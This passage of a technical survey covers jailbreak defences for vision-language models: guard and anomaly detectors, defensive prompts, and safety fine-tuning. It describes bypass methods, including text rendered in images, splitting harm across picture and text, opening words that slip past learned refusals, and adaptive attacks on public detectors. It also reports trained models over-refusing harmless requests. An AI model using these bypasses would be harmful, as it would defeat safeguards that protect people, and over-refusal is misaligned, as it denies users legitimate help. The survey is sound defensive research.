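Here *r*<sub>safety</sub> is 1 if the guard labels both the prompt and the reply correctly, 0.5 if it gets one right and 0 if it gets neither. The length of the reasoning, *l*, is on a scale from 0 to 1, and *β* is a cap. The reward is 0 for a fully correct verdict, however long the reasoning, and a wrong verdict brings a penalty that shrinks as the reasoning gets longer. With both labels wrong, the reward is −25 at a length of 0.2 and −6.25 at 0.4. The guard therefore gains from longer reasoning on cases it finds difficult, up to the cap. The formula never rewards brevity, although the researchers present it as a way to balance accuracy against the number of tokens.

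On image-and-text pairs, the 7-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner-VL had an F1 of 85.6, compared with 54.9 for Llama Guard 3 Vision, the predecessor of Llama Guard 4, and 66.0 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general VLM. The test pairs came from SPA-VL, which also supplied GuardReasoner-VL's training pairs, so the model's lead is probably smaller on unfamiliar material. A version that uses less compute scored less than two points lower on average across eight tests of prompts.

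Reasoning delays every request, because the guard writes it one token at a time. If a guard writes 100 tokens a second (an assumed speed), 200 tokens of reasoning add two seconds before the VLM can safely show its answer. A service could limit the delay by having the guard reason only when a quick verdict is uncertain. SingGuard is trained to make both fast and slow judgments, which would suit this approach.

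### Looking for inputs that break easily

Other detectors do without a policy and look for signs that an input is fragile. Many attacks depend on exact wording or on finely adjusted pixels, so a small change can break them, while a harmless question usually gets much the same answer after the change. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, turned this observation into a test:

1. The software makes eight altered copies of the input. For images, it picks at random between rotation, blur and a reduction in the number of colours.
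2. The protected VLM answers all eight.
3. The software turns the answers into vectors and measures how similar each answer is to all the others. Scaled to add up to 1, these similarities give each answer *i* a profile, *Q<sub>i</sub>*.
4. It compares every two profiles by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical:

$$D(Q_i \,\|\, Q_j) = \sum_{x} Q_i(x) \log \frac{Q_i(x)}{Q_j(x)}$$

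If any divergence reaches a threshold (0.025 for images), JailGuard flags the input. It also flags an input if all eight answers are refusals.

JailGuard needs nine answers for a harmless request, eight for the test and one for the user. For text prompts to GPT-3.5, the eight test answers used 3,600 to 4,000 tokens and cost about one US cent. Running them as a batch keeps the delay to one or two seconds but takes more memory. For MiniGPT-4, it adds 3.95 GB to the 15.68 GB the model already needs. In *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) timed JailGuard on five VLMs and found that it took more than eight times as long as an unprotected answer.

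JailGuard caught 88% of 400 image attacks, but the published precision implies that it also flagged about 21% of 600 harmless inputs. Some harmless questions, such as a request for chat group names, can produce a different answer every time. Increasing the number of copies of each input from 2 to 32 raised the share of image attacks caught from 60% to 100%, but it also gave harmless questions more chances to produce an odd answer, so accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 copies for most settings.

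The test also depends on the VLM's own refusals. Xu and colleagues found that JailGuard caught 94% of attacks with GPT-4V and 32% with InstructBLIP, an older open model. If a model complies with all eight copies, the answers agree and JailGuard lets the attack through. This is likely for a question about a photographed alarm panel, because the panel is just as clear when the photograph is slightly blurred. It is also likely for many text-in-image attacks, since Balakrishnan and colleagues found that moderate blur hardly weakened them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew how JailGuard chooses which parts of a prompt to alter. Detection fell by at most six percentage points, but the test covered only typed prompts.

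Xu and colleagues designed a cheaper test, CIDER, for images whose pixels an attacker has optimised. They argue that the optimisation leaves a trace of the harmful request in the picture. CIDER turns the prompt and the picture into vectors, removes noise from the picture in 350 small steps, and computes a new vector every 50 steps. It refuses the request if, for any of the cleaned pictures,

$$\cos(\text{text}, \text{original}) - \cos(\text{text}, \text{cleaned}) > \tau$$

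The cosine measures how close the prompt and the picture are in meaning, and *τ* is the threshold. A large drop suggests that the cleaning removed something related to the prompt. CIDER makes no extra calls to the VLM, and it added about one second per request. It caught about 80% of the attacks it was designed for and lowered the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 60% to zero.

Xu and colleagues set the defence's threshold so that 95% of clean pictures would pass, but the protected models' scores on ordinary tasks fell by about 30%. This is probably because they set the threshold using harmful prompts paired with unrelated clean pictures. Harmless questions are usually about the picture, so cleaning it may reduce the similarity between prompt and picture there too.

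Removing noise also leaves written text readable. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues found that CIDER gave no protection against rendered text at any threshold, and lowered scores on harmless tasks by up to ten points. These results came from an implementation with errors that the researchers later corrected. Still, the failure is to be expected from CIDER's design, because rendered text contains no optimised noise for it to remove. An ordinary photograph in a cross-modal split contains none either.

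### Adding instructions or changing the input

AdaShield has the protected VLM do the screening. It puts an instruction before the user's prompt, telling the model to check the image and text for harmful intent, refuse if it finds any, and otherwise answer normally. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) describes two versions. AdaShield-S uses one handwritten instruction for every request. For AdaShield-A, another language model repeatedly rewrites that instruction using a small set of attacks, producing a pool of variants. The software then adds the variant that best suits each request, or adds nothing if the request resembles none of the known attacks.

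*MMJ-Bench* (2024) tested six older VLMs on MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests with images, and found that an average of 22% of the attacks succeeded. AdaShield-S reduced this to 3.5% and AdaShield-A to 2%. However, the fixed instruction in AdaShield-S can make a model too cautious. *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that it raised the share of MM-SafetyBench attacks that GPT-4o mini refused from 48% to 91%, but 23% of all refusals were then of harmless requests, up from none. With AdaShield-A, the model refused 90% of the attacks and no harmless requests.

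The fixed instruction did far better on a newer model. Jing and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-VL-8B, which refused 53% of the MM-SafetyBench attacks by itself and 99.5% with AdaShield-S. The precision with AdaShield-S implies just one false refusal. SelfGuard, the researchers' own trained detector, missed the same number of attacks but made no false refusals. A builder should therefore try a defensive prompt before anything more elaborate, since it needs no training and no extra model call. It may do worse against an adaptive attacker, who can write a prompt to override the instruction.

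*VLMGuard-R1* (2025) rewrites the user's prompt instead of adding to it. It reasons about the image and the text, then gives the VLM a revised prompt that accounts for the risk. This requires an extra round of reasoning, and the VLM answers a slightly different question from the one the user asked.

*UniGuard* (2024) adds an optimised pattern to the picture and a piece of text, either handwritten or optimised, to the prompt. The attacks in its main test combined optimised pictures with prompts meant to draw toxic language. More than 80% succeeded against an unprotected model, and about 25% succeeded against one protected by UniGuard. The optimised text made replies less fluent, probably because it contains strings that are not normal language. Readable text in an image would probably remain legible under the added pattern, as it does under moderate blur.

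### Learning what harmless pairs look like

Examples of jailbreaks are scarce and go out of date as attackers change their methods. Some detectors therefore learn what harmless inputs have in common and flag inputs that differ. JailDAM and SelfGuard both do this with CLIP, a pair of encoders that map a picture and a matching caption to similar vectors.

JailDAM uses GPT-4o to turn a written policy into a list of harmful concepts, 40 for each category, and CLIP to turn the concepts into vectors. It then measures how strongly the image and the text of an input resemble each concept. An autoencoder, a small network that compresses and rebuilds data, learns to rebuild these measurements for harmless image-text pairs. It rebuilds unfamiliar patterns badly, so a large error is a warning sign. Training took 15 minutes, and JailDAM checked inputs about 60 times faster than the next fastest detector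 tested.

While running, JailDAM also replaces rarely used concepts in its memory with new ones computed from incoming requests. This raised its AUROC by about 0.05 on average. However, these updates also let users change the memory, so an attacker might be able to push useful concepts out of it.

SelfGuard keeps the list of harmful concepts and adds two other kinds of evidence. It starts from 239 harmless pairs, from which software makes three kinds of "pseudo-harmful" sample:

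- For a mismatch, the software gives a picture the text of another pair, replaces important names or objects in the text, or blacks out half of the picture.
- For harmful content, it picks a concept from one of 13 categories, inserts a description into the text and writes a related phrase on the picture.
- For a disguise, it adds a role-play instruction to the text and a harmless phrase, such as "cute puppy", to the picture.

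None of these samples is a real jailbreak, and a picture with the wrong caption is no danger to anyone. They only have to break a pattern that harmless pairs usually follow. From them SelfGuard learns three deviation scores:

- The mismatch score, *S*<sub>bc</sub>, comes from a classifier that receives the vectors of both halves. It is the estimated probability that the picture and the text do not belong together.
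- The harmful-content score, *S*<sub>rec</sub>, is an autoencoder's error in rebuilding the resemblance to harmful concepts, as in JailDAM. Training also encourages harmless inputs to resemble all the concepts about equally, so that a strong resemblance to one of them stands out.
- The format score, *S*<sub>cl</sub>, compares the input with a harmlessly altered version, such as a paraphrase with a cropped picture, and with a disguised version. If the similarities are *s*<sup>+</sup> and *s*<sup>−</sup>, the score is −log[exp(*s*<sup>+</sup>) / (exp(*s*<sup>+</sup>) + exp(*s*<sup>−</sup>))], which rises as the input gets closer to the disguised version.

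The final score is a weighted sum, with weights set during training:

$$E(X) = \alpha S_{bc} + \beta S_{cl} + \gamma S_{rec}$$

SelfGuard flags the pair *X* if *E(X)* exceeds a threshold *τ*. Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 (all invented numbers). The sum is 0.57, of which the mismatch contributes 0.36, so SelfGuard would flag the input at a threshold of 0.45. SelfGuard doesn't need real attacks for training, but Jing and colleagues used 60 harmless examples and 60 harmful ones from MM-SafetyBench to choose the threshold for tests that needed one.

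On three collections of attacks, the mismatch score alone had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.92, while the sum of all three scores had an AUROC of about 0.98. But a mismatch is only a rough clue to a cross-modal split. The alarm panel and the question about getting past it fit together well, even though their combined meaning is suspicious.

Jing and colleagues also tested SelfGuard and JailDAM on the benchmark from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, where the image and the prompt are each harmless alone. SelfGuard's AUROC fell to 0.85, so it would score a random harmless pair as more suspicious than a random attack about 15% of the time. JailDAM's AUROC was 0.59, little better than guessing, presumably because neither the image nor the prompt in such an attack resembles a harmful concept.

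### How SelfGuard compares with other detectors

In their main comparison, Jing and colleagues used attacks from MM-SafetyBench, *FigStep* and JailBreakV-28K, another collection of image jailbreaks. The harmless half of the test data came from MM-Vet, a set of ordinary questions about pictures. The table gives the AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Overall | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K |
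|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard-13B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| LlavaGuard-13B | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| VLGuard-7B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| VLGuard-13B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HiddenDetect-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| HiddenDetect-13B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| GradSafe-7B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| GradSafe-13B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
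| JailDAM | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| SelfGuard | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

HiddenDetect checks a VLM's internal activations for signs of refusal, and GradSafe examines gradients, which training uses to adjust a model. LlavaGuard-13B's 0.38 is worse than guessing, and reversing all its scores would raise the figure to 0.62.

Jing and colleagues apparently did not rerun the ten older entries. The figures for those entries match, to the fourth decimal place, a table that Nian and colleagues published in April 2025. Nian and colleagues were comparing their own detector, JailDAM, with the others. In another experiment in the same paper, they report an AUROC of only 0.87 for JailDAM on JailBreakV-28K, so even its score seems to depend on the setup.

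Some of the low scores are poor measures of the tools. LlavaGuard is designed to moderate pictures, and VLGuard is a training set, so the table lists two LLaVA models fine-tuned on it. VLGuard-13B has the same score on all three collections, which suggests that it gave almost every input the same verdict. JailGuard ran on MiniGPT-4, an old model with weak refusals. SelfGuard's lead over JailDAM is small in this table, and the matched test with harmless rendered text is better evidence that SelfGuard is an improvement.

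AUROC also hides the choice that a builder has to make. Jing and colleagues published SelfGuard's precision and recall at five thresholds. All the figures fit a test with 218 harmful and 218 harmless inputs, and from that the false positive rate follows:

| Threshold | Harmful inputs caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 33.9% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 17.4% |
| 0.40 | 98.2% | 13.8% |
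| 0.45 | 91.7% | 5.5% |
| 0.50 | 68.8% | 0.9% |

At the strictest setting for false alarms, SelfGuard missed almost a third of the attacks and still flagged harmless inputs at nine times the rate that a service with a 0.1% limit could accept. The test is too small to show whether any threshold would meet that limit, since one false alarm among 218 inputs is 0.46%. Unusual requests cause more false alarms. SelfGuard flagged 20% of harmless questions that were long, complex or written in an instruction style, while JailDAM flagged 35% and the two VLGuard models about 40%. SelfGuard flagged 7% of harmless role-play prompts, and JailDAM flagged 34%.

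With error rates like these, SelfGuard is better suited to choosing inputs for a second check than to refusing them. It takes 0.058 seconds per input on one consumer graphics card, so a service could run it on every image and send whatever it flags to a slower guard. Its developers similarly use two thresholds to sort inputs into safe, doubtful and unsafe. The VLM receives safe inputs unchanged, doubtful ones with an added instruction to check for harm, and unsafe ones with an instruction to refuse.

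None of the attackers in these tests knew about SelfGuard. Jing and colleagues tried pictures with pixels optimised against a VLM, and the AUROC stayed above 0.96, but nobody had optimised those pictures to evade the detector too. The researchers leave to future work attacks on SelfGuard that adjust the picture and text together. Such an attack looks feasible because the code and CLIP are public, so an attacker could test inputs on a private copy until one passed.

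## Training the model on harmful image and text requests

If a guard misses an attack, the VLM itself may still refuse the request. Developers strengthen these refusals through safety fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning needs no second model and usually adds no delay, so its overhead looks small compared with a detector's. Its side effects are harder to notice, partly because the usual ability tests don't detect them.

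### Why refusals learned from text fail on images

Gong and colleagues blamed the connector, which makes a picture of a request understandable to the language model without triggering its refusals. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, found that turning a language model into a VLM is another cause, because it weakens refusals even for typed requests. They sent the same typed questions, with no image, to language models and to the VLMs built on them, and counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as compliance. The language model Vicuna-7B complied with 9.5% of the unsafe questions in XSTest, compared with 26.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the VLM built on it.

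Some of the damage to LLaVA's refusals came from unsafe training data. Llama Guard flagged 247 examples, including sexual content and jailbreak prompts. When Zong and colleagues removed them and retrained the model, it still complied with 22.5% of the unsafe questions. Either Llama Guard missed many unsafe examples, or training on harmless questions about pictures also weakens refusals.

More safety training on text alone makes the model safer only on text requests. Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on a text-only safety set and, separately, on VLGuard, their own set of images with text. Both runs included the same 5,000 ordinary examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

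| Safety data | Typed request, no image | Harmful question, harmless image | Harmful image | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 87.5 | 72.6 | 90.4 |
| Text only | 0.0 | 85.1 | 56.6 | 87.0 |
| VLGuard | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The second column of figures is surprising because the text-only training hardly helped, even though the harmful question was typed and the model had just learned to refuse such questions. This fits the finding by Gou and colleagues that even an irrelevant picture suppresses refusals.

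Instructions to refuse also transfer poorly from text to images. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) told LLaVA-CoT, a VLM that reasons before answering, that the next prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. The ASR fell from 55.6% to zero for typed requests, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% when the same requests were in an image. The two results aren't fully comparable, because LLaVA-CoT doesn't use its multimodal reasoning mode without an image.

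Refusals may also depend on the kind of answer a user asks for. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared 15,401 harmful requests in two forms, one asking a question about an image and the other asking the model to point at something in it. Models refused far less often when asked to point. Fine-tuning that included pointing requests improved refusals for both forms, including on a type of harm left out of the training data.

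### What the training minimises

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, write the general objective of safety fine-tuning as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_u(\theta; D_u) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *D<sub>u</sub>* is a set of unsafe requests, and *D<sub>r</sub>* is a set of ordinary requests. The loss *ℓ<sub>u</sub>* is high when the model handles unsafe requests badly, and *ℓ<sub>r</sub>* is high when it answers ordinary requests badly. In the simplest version, each request has a target reply (a refusal for the unsafe ones), and both losses measure how low a probability the model assigns to that reply.

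The weight *γ* sets how much ordinary performance the training may give up for safety. As an invented example, suppose a change to the model's parameters would lower the unsafe loss by 0.3 and raise the ordinary loss by 0.2. With *γ* = 1 the total falls by 0.1, so the change is an improvement, but with *γ* = 2 the total rises by 0.1, so training would avoid it.

Adding ordinary examples to a mixed training set has much the same effect as raising *γ*. Zong and colleagues tested this with the safe half of XSTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a Python process. LLaVA originally answered 91.2% of them. After training on VLGuard alone, it answered 41.6%, even though about a third of VLGuard is harmless questions with helpful answers. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples raised this to 80.8%, but also raised compliance with XSTest's unsafe questions from zero to 6%. The average score on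 visual ability tests was about 61.5 both before training and after training on VLGuard alone, so those tests would not have revealed the drop on harmless questions.

### VLGuard and SPA-VL

VLGuard, the dataset used to train two of the weak detectors in the last comparison, can also be used to train a VLM to refuse harmful requests. Its training portion has 2,000 images, of which 977 are harmful. GPT-4V wrote a question and a reasoned refusal for each harmful image, and a harmless and a harmful question, with replies, for each of the others, giving about 3,000 examples in total. A developer can train a finished VLM on these examples together with some ordinary data, or mix them into the VLM's original training data, where they made up 0.3% of the total for LLaVA. Both methods worked about equally well on LLaVA. For another VLM, MiniGPT-v2, training on the examples afterwards cut compliance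 with harmful images from 87% to 12%, a much weaker result than LLaVA's.

The training also worked on at least one kind of harm that the training data didn't include. Zong and colleagues removed all privacy examples from a 500-image sample of VLGuard, and the model trained on the rest still refused every harmful image in that category. The training protected less completely against deliberate attacks. When the attacker added an instruction to begin the reply with an enthusiastic agreement, LLaVA still complied with 13% of typed requests, down from 78% before the training.

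Preference training shows the model two replies to the same request and teaches it which is better, whereas supervised training on refusals shows it only one good reply. In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built 100,788 such preference examples, 93,258 of them for training. They searched a web collection for images matching 53 kinds of harm and had Google's Gemini write three questions or statements for each image. Twelve VLMs supplied replies, and GPT-4V compared two of these for harmlessness and helpfulness. It then compared them again in reverse order to cancel any preference for whichever reply came first.

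One way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y^+; m, q) - r(y^-; m, q)\,]\big)$$

The image is *m*, the question is *q*, and *y*<sup>+</sup> and *y*<sup>−</sup> are the better and the worse reply. In standard DPO, *r* is the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's current probability and its probability when training began. The function *σ* maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and *β* sets how sensitive the loss is to changes in *r*. The loss falls as the better reply becomes more probable relative to the worse one. As an alternative, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a separate model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

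On MM-SafetyBench, DPO reduced LLaVA's average ASR from 20.5% to 0.6%, and PPO reduced it to 0.45%. More training examples helped up to a point. With DPO, 1,000 examples reduced the ASR only to 18.8% and 10,000 reduced it to 2.5%, but going from 30,000 to 90,000 raised it slightly. When the replies in a set of 10,000 examples came only from the three safest models, 65% of typed attacks with an added agreement phrase still succeeded, compared with 6.5% when the replies came from all twelve models. Training apparently has to include bad replies for a model to learn to avoid them.

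The final scores of VLGuard and SPA-VL don't show which dataset works better. Both studies tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, before any safety training, on plain harmful requests from AdvBench. Zong and colleagues got 6.5%, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues got 98%. Differences in the surrounding prompt or in the judging must explain the gap.

### Teaching the model to combine picture and text

In VLGuard, either the picture or the question is usually harmful by itself. Newer datasets include examples whose parts are harmful only in combination. The dataset in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) has 4,000 training and 2,185 test examples, and each test example pairs a neutral question with two images. For example, images of a camera and a bedroom are harmless separately but can suggest secret filming when shown together. The training replies explain the danger,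 which is meant to keep the model from giving a stock refusal.

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues went further and trained on the contrast between safe and unsafe requests. Their dataset, ContraSafe-VL, has 53,101 examples, including 10,115 pairs in which the question is identical and only the picture makes one version safe and the other unsafe. The hallway alarm panel and the video game would make such a pair.

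To make the pairs, a large VLM wrote questions that were harmless without the picture, and an image editor changed the picture just enough to switch the label between safe and harmful. Some edits made a dangerous scene safe and others did the reverse, because if every edited picture were harmful, the model could learn to spot the editing. Three other models voted on the labels, and a pair stayed in the set only if its two halves received opposite labels.

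Wu and colleagues add a second loss to DPO for these pairs. It keeps the reply fixed and swaps the picture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CoPO} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y; m, q) - r(y; m', q)\,]\big)$$

If *y* is a refusal that suits the hallway picture *m*, the loss falls when that refusal gains more probability with *m* than with the game picture *m′*. If *y* is a helpful answer about the game, *m* is the game picture and *m′* is the hallway picture. DPO alone teaches the model which reply is better, and this term teaches it to base that preference on the picture.

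Across eight safety benchmarks, training raised the share of replies judged harmless from 71.5% to 96.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 92.0% to 96.4% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. On the benchmark from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, where the image and the text each look harmless, Qwen3-VL-8B already scored 98.2% before training and gained only 0.6 points. The trained Qwen3-VL-8B was still weakest against ready-made jailbreaks, giving harmful replies to about 20% of those in JailBreakV. With preference training on SPA-VL instead, the figure was about 16%.

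Over-refusal averaged 6.3% for Qwen2-VL-7B on two sets of harmless requests that look sensitive, and general ability changed by less than a point on average for all three models tested. One reservation is that SingGuard, which scored the final replies, was also one of the three models that voted on the training labels, so any systematic error in its judgments would affect both the training and the evaluation.

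### Reasoning before the answer

Several methods train the VLM to reason about safety before it replies. *SafeCoT* (2025) uses short reasoning and equal amounts of safety and ordinary data. Its safety data include most of MM-SafetyBench, so a good score on that benchmark would be weaker evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar attacks. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the model to reflect on unsafe attempts and correct them. *SafeGRPO* (2025) replaces human labels with rules that reward a well-formed chain of reasoning, correct safety tags and a final reply consistent with those tags.

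In other training sets, a stronger model writes the reasoning for the VLM to copy. Yousaf and colleagues suspected that the VLM also learns the stronger model's threshold for refusing. They fine-tuned LLaVA-CoT on VLGuard and on two sets with reasoning of this kind, Think-in-Safety and MSR-Align. They measured the ASR on *FigStep* and a small version of JailBreakV-28K, and over-refusal on two sets of harmless requests with alarming words or pictures.

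| Training of LLaVA-CoT | ASR (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 30.7 |
| VLGuard | 0.5 | 93.2 |
| MSR-Align | 11.7 | 59.6 |
| Think-in-Safety | 2.8 | 71.7 |
| Self-written reasoning | 1.7 | 55.9 |

The model trained on VLGuard refused almost everything that looked sensitive. When shown a photograph of a basketball game with the word "Shoot!!", the model trained on Think-in-Safety refused to say whether the phrase was safe, on the grounds that its double meaning might be misunderstood.

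The last row is the paper's own method, in which LLaVA-CoT writes its own training examples. For each unsafe request, the model drafts its reasoning, revises it after a hint about the harm, and then uses a second hint to write a suitable final reply. It answers safe requests without hints. Both hints were necessary. When only the reasoning was guided, the ASR after training was 29.9%, because a model can describe a danger correctly and still help with the request.

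With the same training requests, self-written examples led to an over-refusal rate of 55.9%, 16 points lower than with Think-in-Safety. This is good evidence that the source of the examples matters, but the rate is still nearly twice that of the untrained model. On R1-OneVision, another reasoning VLM, the method refused fewer harmless requests than Think-in-Safety but let through slightly more attacks.

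### When refusal attaches to the wording

The near-zero ASRs after VLGuard training suggest that the model has learned to recognise harm. Chen, Yao and colleagues tested this by rewording the requests. They mainly tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with VLGuard mixed into its training. This model failed to refuse properly on only 0.23% of VLGuard's unsafe queries, or about one in 442. They rewrote each query to begin with a particular common word, without changing the query's meaning. They counted an attack as successful if the reply was not a refusal and a judge model found it relevant to the query.

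The main reported success rate for a single reworded attempt is about 29%, though a more detailed breakdown gives 24.7%. If the attacker could try three or more versions and needed only one to work, the rate passed 50%, and with many versions it approached 90%. Ordinary paraphrases without the special word didn't work however many the researchers tried, so persistence alone doesn't explain the result.

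Chen and colleagues had found the word by counting the first words of the questions in VLGuard. More than 80% of the harmless questions started with the same word, and another word started only harmful ones. During training, the model could often predict a refusal most easily from the first word, and it seems to have done so. When the researchers blanked out the first word of a harmful query, the probability of a refusal rose sharply.

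The same shortcut produces over-refusal. A model that judges questions by their openings will answer some dangerous ones and also refuse harmless ones that open in a way it associates with harm. The fine-tuned model refused 4.5% of VLGuard's harmless queries in their original wording, but 91.8% after a single rewording with the suspicious opening.

Preference training did not prevent the problem. In a LLaVA model trained on SPA-VL with PPO, a different opening word raised the attack success rate from about 12% to nearly 30% with one attempt and more than 60% with many. Another opening word raised refusals of harmless questions from about 39% to 79%. Blurring the pictures, adding noise or changing their colours made almost no difference to the VLGuard models, as one would expect if the shortcut is entirely in the text.

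JailDAM and HiddenDetect had a similar problem because they treated rendered text as a sign of an attack. The fix in both cases is to make the harmful and harmless halves of the data look alike. ContraSafe-VL does this for its paired examples, because the two questions in each pair are identical and so begin with the same word. But these pairs make up only 38% of its examples, and none of the eight safety benchmarks that Wu and colleagues used tests for this shortcut.

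### Removing the harmful response instead of teaching a refusal

Chen and colleagues propose dropping the refusals from the training data, so that training doesn't teach the model to link an opening word to a refusal. They keep the general objective but try two replacements for the unsafe loss, both from machine unlearning, a family of methods meant to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model.

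Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material:

$$\ell_u = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_u}\, \| M_\theta(x) - c\,v \|_2^2$$

Here *x* is a harmful query joined to a harmful answer, *M<sub>θ</sub>(x)* is the set of activations it produces in layers 4 to 6 of the network, *v* is a random vector and *c* is a scaling factor. Training pushes the activations towards the random vector, so the later layers receive noise instead of a meaningful request. For ordinary inputs, a matching term keeps the activations close to their original values.

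Negative preference optimisation (NPO) works on probabilities. It treats the unsafe data as the rejected half of a preference pair that has no preferred half. If *ρ* is the probability the model now gives to an unsafe example divided by the probability it gave before training, the loss simplifies to

$$\ell_u = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \rho^{\beta}\right)$$

With the researchers' setting of *β* = 0.6, the loss is 2.31 at the start, when *ρ* = 1, and 0.20 once the example has become a hundred times less probable. The curve flattens as *ρ* approaches zero, so an example's effect on training fades as the model becomes less likely to produce it.

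Using only the retention terms designed for language models often made the VLMs unstable or ruined them. Chen and colleagues therefore added the normal fine-tuning loss on ordinary data. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard, in percent. The reworded attack allows up to three attempts, and each harmless query is reworded once.

| Model | ASR, original | ASR, reworded | Harmless refused, original | Harmless refused, reworded |
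|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.3 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| VLGuard, mixed in | 0.2 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 91.8 |
| VLGuard, post hoc | 0.2 | 46.8 | 2.7 | 90.8 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 |

The unlearned models do slightly worse on the original queries and far better on the reworded ones. *Safety Mirage* reports that unlearning cuts ASR by up to 60.27% and needless refusals by over 84.20%. Both figures are percentage-point differences between a supervised and an unlearned model on reworded queries. The first comes from the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, whose ASR was 69.23% with post-hoc training and 8.96% with RMU. The second is the difference between 91.76% and 7.56% in the last column of the table.

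The fall in needless refusals may overstate the benefit to users. The RMU-trained model answered 94% of the original unsafe queries with something irrelevant and refused fewer than 5%. The over-refusal measure counts only refusals, so it would miss any nonsense the model gave in reply to harmless but suspicious-looking questions. Accuracy on four ordinary tests fell by less than two points, which rules out widespread damage, but those tests contain few questions that resemble harmful ones. An irrelevant reply is also worse for an honest user than a refusal, because it doesn't explain what went wrong.

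Chen and colleagues did not attack the unlearned models with a method adapted to them. The opening words came from biases in the supervised training data, which unlearning was designed to avoid. They also tried GCG, which computes a string of characters to break a model's refusals. They computed the string on the original LLaVA, from a single harmful example, and reused it on the others. It raised the original model's ASR only from 64% to 73%, so the 2.3% for RMU and 3.9% for NPO are weak evidence of robustness. An adaptive attacker would compute the string on the unlearned model itself, or look for phrasings that avoid the scrambled region. The tests measured only the replies, so they do not show whether the harmful knowledge is gone or just harder to reach.

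### What AI companies report about images

These experiments used open models, mostly small and some old. For the commercial models that most people use, the main source is the companies' own safety reports, whose headline results often combine all types of input. OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from hired attackers, while refusing fewer harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, still responded harmlessly to a high proportion of single harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Neither statement gives a rate for images.

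Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a second-hand collection of scores, has older figures for image inputs. It lists OpenAI's main GPT-5 model of 2025 at 98.6 to 100 in six categories of harm, including hate, self-harm and attack planning, and the reasoning model o3 at 93.5 to 98.7. The scores appear to be percentages of safe replies, which would mean that both models responded safely to most of the harmful image requests in the test.

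Scores can be much lower when someone is trying to break the model. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) independently evaluated models that newer ones have since replaced. According to its project page, XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, 97.24% of GPT-5.2's replies were safe under adversarial image-and-text tests, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL dropped to about 60% on one of the benchmarks. Models often failed by giving dangerous detail in the style of a neutral academic analysis. It is hard to credit such results to training alone, because a commercial service may have filters around the model.

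### The price of retraining

Building the training data takes more money and effort than running the training. Post-hoc training of LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard took less than an hour on two A100 graphics processors. Zong and colleagues stopped at 2,000 training images because GPT-4V was expensive. Wu and colleagues collected nine candidate replies for each of their 53,101 requests, nearly half a million in all, and then scored them.

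A developer can reuse the data but has to train and test each new model again, and the side effects vary. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained two VLMs on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's training set. LLaVA remained as helpful as before. InternVL2-8B became overdefensive and noticeably less helpful, probably because the ordinary examples did not come from its own training data. People who download an open model often can't get its original training data, so they are in the same position as with InternVL2-8B. The older datasets are still in use despite this. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) used VLGuard, SPA-VL and the multi-image set as its three training baselines for newer VLMs.

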